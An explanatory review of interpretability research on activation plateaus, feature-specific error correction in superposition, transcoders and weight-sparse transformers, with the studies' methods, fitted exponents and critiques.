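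Larger models have plateaus too. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the activations from one prompt to another in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between two very similar prompts, it changed at a steady rate. Untrained models had no plateaus, and the plateaus' edges became sharper with more training and in larger models. Gemma, a family of models from Google, was the exception.

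Neurons seem to produce the plateaus. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, each additional layer makes the plateau flatter and its edge sharper. Freezing the outputs of the neuron layers at their average values removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect. Error correction in superposition would produce this pattern, but so would many other nonlinear computations.

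Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the paper on universal AND, objected that plateaus don't require superposition. Texts that differ slightly usually have the same likely continuation, so an accurate model must be insensitive to small changes around the activations it normally produces. Training doesn't require the same insensitivity around activations that never occur. Heimersheim accepted that superposition need not be the cause, but replied that some mechanism in the model must still be correcting the errors. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus only "weak evidence" for such a mechanism.

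In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report a result that fits less well with error correction. They built artificial activations by adding directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, with the same strengths as in a real activation. If the model corrected each dictionary feature separately, these combinations should have had plateaus too. But their plateaus were weaker than those around real activations, and no flatter than those around random ones. So either the dictionary entries are not the features that the model corrects, or the plateaus depend on which features occur together.

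### A flawed comparison of directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the model's predictions sooner than pushing it towards a random one. They took this as a sign that the model responds differently to feature directions than to other directions, because the difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features.

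Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with pushing one activation towards another. The push adds the target but also removes part of the original, which has a large effect of its own. They instead pushed along the difference between two other activations, which doesn't remove any of the original. Real directions then had almost the same effect as random ones with the same overall statistics as real activations. Dictionary directions had more effect than this random baseline for some autoencoders and less for others. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 report saying that he is less confident in its result on directions.

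### Pure directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a more specific test. They did not ask whether feature directions have large effects, but whether they have larger effects than mixtures of the same directions. For two candidate directions, u₁ and u₂, the test works as follows:

1. Record the residual stream h at an early layer, usually layer 2, for the last token of a short passage of web text.
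2. Rotate h by an angle θ towards a direction u, which has length 1 and is at right angles to h. The result is h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u, which has the same length as h.
3. Put h(θ) back into the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer has moved. Take the median over 30 passages.
4. Find the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is half of the largest distance that the less responsive of the two directions produces. This angle is the plateau-breaking angle.
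5. Repeat the measurement for mixtures, u = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, with φ running from 0° (only u₁) to 90° (only u₂).

The rotation shrinks the original activation by the same amount for every direction, which avoids the flaw in the earlier comparison. Measuring a distance inside the model avoids another flaw. Giglemiani and colleagues had found that a steady push just before the output produces a plateau-like curve in the predictions, even though no layers remain to correct anything.

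Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and θ that of a mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the measurements with

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

Each bracket is the push along one direction, as a fraction of the push needed along that direction alone. The exponent p is chosen to fit the data and is not the probability that a feature is active. The equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at p = 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows.

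In an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the two fractions are equal. At p = 2, each has to reach 0.71, so the mixed push must be exactly as long as a push in a pure direction. The model then reacts only to the length of the push. When p is very large, each fraction has to reach almost 1, so the mixed push must be 41% longer than a pure one. This is the case from the start of the section, in which each feature has its own threshold.

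### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

At p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of the squares of the push's components along each feature's direction. An n × n matrix describes any such sum, where n is now the number of dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix has at most n independent axes, so it can't favour more than n directions over all others. For example, if three equally weighted directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, the three squares for a push of length 1 in that plane add up to 1.5 whichever way it points, so the response is the same in every direction.

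Even with no more features than dimensions, p = 2 does not work well. If some features are more sensitive than others, a mixture of two sensitive ones has more effect than the least sensitive feature alone. When p is greater than 2, one large share contributes more than several small ones with the same sum of squares, and the limit of n directions no longer applies.

### Wealth, gender and the controls

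The main model was Gemma-2-9B, and the main candidates were contrastive directions. Each is the average difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in a single concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. Rotating the activations towards the poor end of the wealth direction made the model continue a neutral sentence with a story about poverty. Rotating them towards a mixture of this and the female end of the gender direction produced a story about a homeless woman.

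For wealth and gender, the fitted exponent was 2.40, and the measured points lay 1.2% from the curve on average. At that exponent, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 6% longer than either direction alone. For example, if each direction alone broke the plateau at 20°, the mixture would break it at about 21°, compared with 29° if the thresholds were fully separate.

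The table gives the averages over many pairs. The last column follows from the mean exponent, again for two equally sensitive directions.

| Type of direction | How the researchers chose it | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Dictionary | Most active entries of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
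| Optimised | Search for a large effect on a later layer | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal component | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | No selection | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The random differences are the most useful control. They come from real activations in the same way as the contrastive directions, but the prompts in a pair have no concept in common. Their exponent stays close to 2, so subtracting activations does not alone explain the higher exponents.

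The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then varied the layers, the measure of change, the threshold, the text source and the token position. Across all these settings, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions step by step towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

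### A network with known features

The researchers checked the method against known features by applying it to a toy network from *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026). The network's input is a list of up to 16,384 features, two of them active, with random noise added to every entry. The network has to return the list without the noise, using only 1,024 neurons. Each neuron applies the cube of the tanh function, which makes small values much smaller and limits large ones. The weights are random, and the researchers fitted little more than two scale factors.

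The exponent for the true features was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest when the network had the most features per neuron. It fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from the features. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features had exponents between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to those of the contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the exponent for a language model's true features is probably higher than the one they measured.

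The toy network confirms that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but it is less helpful for interpreting particular values, and the researchers put little weight on them. In the version with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along a feature, 4.7 along an equal mixture and 5.9 along a random direction. An active feature in this network has a value of 1, so the test measures responses to pushes about four times the size of a normal signal.

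The same concern applies to language models. A threshold at half of the largest response marks the point where later layers have changed a great deal, but interference from a few overlapping features should be much smaller.

### Few directions and a small effect

The 318 contrastive pairs come from only 33 directions, of which 10 are natural languages and 9 are programming languages. The intervals in the table account for this reuse, but the 33 concepts may still not be typical of what a model represents. The dictionary test, run only in Gemma, also used 33 directions. These were the most active of about 16,000 entries, whereas superposition mainly concerns features that are rarely active.

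The optimised directions are weaker evidence than the other two kinds of candidate. The search selects directions that the model is unusually sensitive to, so a mixture of two of them is likely to have less effect whatever the cause. Their interval also extends down to 2.01, so it overlaps with the controls.

An extra push of 3% to 6% is far below the 41% that separate thresholds would require. Imperfect directions could explain part of the gap, as the toy network suggests. The equation may explain another part, because it includes only the two directions being tested. Every other feature also overlaps slightly with the push, and there may be very many. With 40,000 equally sensitive features in 4,000 dimensions and an exponent of 2.3, these overlaps would together contribute about three times as much as the tested feature. They would make all directions look more alike and pull the fitted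 exponent towards 2. This also suggests that the true exponent is higher, but it makes it hard to tell from the measured value how much error correction occurs.

Heimersheim co-wrote all the plateau studies described here, so the replications across models are not independent of one another.

### From error correction to shared neurons

An exponent above 2 can arise without any shared neurons. Suppose a network has one neuron for "car" and another for "dog", and each computes ReLU(x − 1/3). Neither neuron responds to a small push along its own feature, so an equal mixture of the two again has to be 41% longer than a pure push to have an effect. Such thresholds are useful against any noise, including irrelevant variation in the text.

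A model could also store features in superposition but compute each one on its own neuron. It would still have to filter out interference whenever it read a feature, which could push its exponent above 2. The experiment therefore can't distinguish storing features in superposition from computing them in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations for plateaus. Models might learn a general robustness in training, or real activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers might pull stray activations back towards it. Layers may also correct one another for reasons unrelated to interference. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports such corrections in five of seven major families of open models and suggests that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable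 ones.

Computing in superposition over many layers requires error correction that favours features, and language models show signs of it. An exponent of 2 for every candidate feature would have been weak evidence against such computation, because the candidates might not have been real features. An exponent above 2 makes such computation somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on how often networks without it would give the same result, which nobody has measured. The online post *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* states that it cannot directly show that computation in superposition happens.

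They had also hoped to discover features by searching for directions with the highest exponents. In early attempts, they found directions that had high exponents but did not otherwise behave like features. They now think an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

A more direct test would be to find the neurons that remove the noise and disable them. If the model relies on error correction, errors should then grow from layer to layer.

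## Building the larger sparse network directly

If a dense network behaves like a noisy copy of a larger sparse one, researchers should be able to build the larger network and compare the two. Some have tried to extract a wide network, whose neurons are mostly inactive, from an existing model. Others have trained a sparse network from the start and compared it with a dense network that has the same loss.

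### Replacing neurons with a wider layer

A transcoder could serve as the larger network because it takes the input of a layer of neurons and approximates the layer's output. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored transcoders as sparse replacements for the dense layers of language models. A sparse autoencoder can't serve as the larger network, because it only reconstructs activations that the model has already computed.

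The method can be checked on a network that really is sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active ones pass on their values. They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 units and eight active. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of 1%, compared with 3.8% for the autoencoder. But the true neurons' output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.71 with their closest matches in the transcoder, and 0.47 with those in the autoencoder. The transcoder's units therefore matched the true neurons only roughly, even though it had the right size and sparsity and its outputs were almost perfect.

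Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the neurons of a language model at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose units read from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Rₗxₗ)

y'ₗ = W₁→ₗa₁ + W₂→ₗa₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the activities of the transcoder's units there, and y'ₗ is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. Rₗ and the W tables hold the weights for reading and writing. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the sum of the squared error over all layers and a penalty on active units.

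Replacing the neurons with these predictions and leaving attention unchanged gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million units, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its error was about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases by including only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million units, of which 235 were active on an average token, had an error of 21.7%.

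A 50% match is hard to interpret as evidence for or against the simulation hypothesis, because the mismatches could come from compounding errors, too few units, or computations that have no sparse form. Errors can compound because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was not trained on altered inputs.

### Patching in the errors

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (which rescale the residual stream) at their original values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output, but only because the construction guarantees it.

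In one representative comparison, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens through the transcoder's units, and the rest started at the patches, or error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced back to the input. Error terms make up nearly all the activity on some prompts. For example, the researchers could not trace why the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled text, because almost all the activity on the scrambled words was error.

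Exact outputs would not settle the matter anyway, because different circuits can compute the same function. Two small networks for "exactly one of x and y" show this:

first network: x + y − 2ReLU(x + y − 1)

second network: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

The two networks agree whenever x and y are 0 or 1, but only the first has a neuron that detects both features together. This difference shows when both inputs are 0.5, since the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Shi and colleagues therefore treat successful substitution and causal explanation as separate claims.

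Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, and larger transcoders made this worse. The replacement model therefore approximates the original reasonably well over a few layers but poorly over many.

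Cross-layer units can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen units, reinforced by a Denmark unit. The cross-layer version merged the Copenhagen units into the first layer. This makes the circuit easier to read but removes the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark, even if the original model has it. The sparsity penalty encourages this merging because a unit that writes to two layers counts as one active unit instead of two. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports the same fault in a toy model with known circuits, where the transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single steps.

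### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Building the larger network requires the connections between its units as well as the units themselves. A researcher can calculate these connections, known as virtual weights, by multiplying the weights that write one unit's output by the weights that read another's input. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why many virtual weights play no part in the simulated computation.

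They return to the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and treat it as a network that copies each feature. The simulated network needs one connection per feature, from the feature to itself. But the table U = WᵀW contains a connection for every pair. For the earlier pentagon of five features, U has 25 entries, and the false readings from before appear among them:

| Connection | Number | Value |
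|---|---|---|
| A feature to itself | 5 | 1 |
| A feature to a neighbouring arrow | 10 | 0.31 |
| A feature to an arrow further away | 10 | −0.81 |

Only the first five weights do the copying. The other twenty are interference weights, which arise because the arrows overlap. Someone who read the table without knowing the task might conclude that each feature strongly suppresses two others.

The main example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. Of the 10,000 connections, only the 100 that copy each feature are needed. The other 9,900 are interference, with a typical size of 0.2 even if the feature directions have length 1 and are spread out as well as possible. To tell the two kinds apart, Olah and colleagues removed each connection and measured the change in loss. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The copying connections were clearly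 positive in both networks, while the interference connections in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Size distinguishes real connections from interference weights only in easy cases like this one. In a harder version, 128 features shared 16 dimensions and the network had to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a random matrix with few nonzero entries. Some real connections were no larger than the interference weights, so discarding small connections would also discard parts of the circuit.

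One host weight can also implement several simulated ones. In the car-and-dog code, h = car − dog, doubling h doubles whichever feature is active, so a single host weight of 2 implements two simulated weights of 2. Adding the two simulated weights together, as the constructions for packed circuits do, would wrongly give 4. The limit of about one simulated weight per host weight therefore applies to unrelated circuits, and circuits that do similar things can exceed it.

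### An interference weight in a real transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this connection has on the prediction is harmful, but other connections outweigh it.

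This connection runs directly from an input token to an output token, so it can't be an artefact of a badly chosen dictionary. It shows interference in the 256-dimensional residual stream that 4,096 tokens share. Because the path doesn't pass through any neurons, it provides no evidence about shared neurons.

Turner and colleagues then replaced the neurons with a transcoder and wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, transcoder units and outputs. This expanded the model from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million. They ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the predictions and removed the weakest first:

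| Share of connections kept | Number kept (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.07 |

When they kept only 1%, about as many as the original model has weights, predictions became much worse.

The larger network is therefore much less sparse than the hypothesis suggests. Fifty million connections is about 17 times the number of original weights, and they can't all be independent, because they are products of the much smaller tables of the model and its transcoder. By another estimate, the most helpful 2.4% of connections, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the benefit. But that estimate comes from a sample of 7,765 connections and doesn't account for the effect of removing many together. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would give a sparser network, but nobody has found one for this model, even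 though it has only one layer.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Any extraction method might find the wrong network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this risk by training a sparse network directly. They trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The networks started dense, and the share of weights kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A milder rule also limited activity to a quarter of the units at each point in the network.

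With so few connections, a neuron can take input from only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons. To test whether this separates the circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it while the others were held at their average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code.

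The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections do something else. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several components that also had other functions. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even to a network trained this way.

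Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems.

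### Circuits that pruning can invent

The 16-fold difference depends on the search for small circuits. Drori (2026) found that such a search can find circuits the network doesn't use, in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained similar models on simple stories. The sparse ones usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had reported, but the advantage was weak on one of three tasks.

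Drori then invented a nonsense task that no model would learn from stories, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found about 30 components that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". So removing the right components from a large network can produce behaviour that the whole network never had.

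Another test used sentences with two names, where the pronoun has to match the first. In the examples used for the search, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Many searches found only circuits that used this shortcut. The shortcut fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have used another method.

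These results count against the search, not sparse training. Drori also set removed components to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing those components at their average values, but may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues also tried removing the circuit and leaving everything else in place, which badly damaged performance. This shows that the components matter, but they could still play a different role in the full network than in the circuit. The size comparison needs repeating with a stricter search.

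### Linking a sparse network to a dense one

The readable circuits in a sparse model may be unrelated to those in any dense model. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back at every layer. Training rewarded both accurate translation and agreement with the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

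Gao and colleagues then changed a single value in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In code where a string opened with a double quotation mark, they shifted the sparse model's signal for the type of mark towards "single". The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, which made a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has directions that correspond to these signals, and its later layers respond to them. The results don't show how the dense model computes the signals, because training forced the two sets of activations to correspond. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

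Sparse and dense models also share a failure, which is better evidence that they use a common method. One sparse circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability, which had no bridge to it. Both may well use averaging, but the shared error doesn't show how many neurons the dense models use for it or what else those neurons do.

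Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether a larger network is needed. They found that a model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as the entries of sparse autoencoders do. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did clearly better than neurons on their measures, so the answer seems to depend on the measure. If a few of the model's existing neurons can explain a behaviour, finding a small circuit for it is not by itself evidence of a hidden larger network.

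### Equal loss and unequal size

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicted the stories as well as the sparse model with 8,192 neurons, eight of them active. In an automated test where guessing would score 0.50, descriptions of the sparse model's neurons scored 0.87 and descriptions of the dense model's scored 0.61.

This looks like a host network simulating one eight times as wide, but there is a simpler explanation. Limiting a layer to eight active neurons makes its predictions worse, and extra width makes up for the loss. Across 35 models, the fitted trend was

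loss = 1.696 × (width factor)^−0.038 × (active neurons)^−0.015

The width factor is the number of neurons divided by 256. By this formula, a network reduced from 64 active neurons to eight needs to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The extra neurons may therefore compensate for a limit on active neurons that the dense model never had, and the dense model may compute quite different features from the sparse one.

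The number of weights doesn't determine which network is larger either. The sparse model's layers of neurons have eight times as many weights as the dense model's, whereas the hand-built simulations of packed circuits have no more weights than their hosts. Most of the weights in Gao and colleagues' models are zero, but counting only the nonzero weights understates the models' size, because the positions of those weights also hold information. Choosing which million of a billion weights are nonzero takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, comparable to the 8 or 16 bits that often store a weight's value.

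Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate their sparse one, so the network being simulated was known in advance. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 sparse neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture. A dense layer can therefore learn to share neurons when its target is a wider sparse layer, but ordinary training on text provides no such target.
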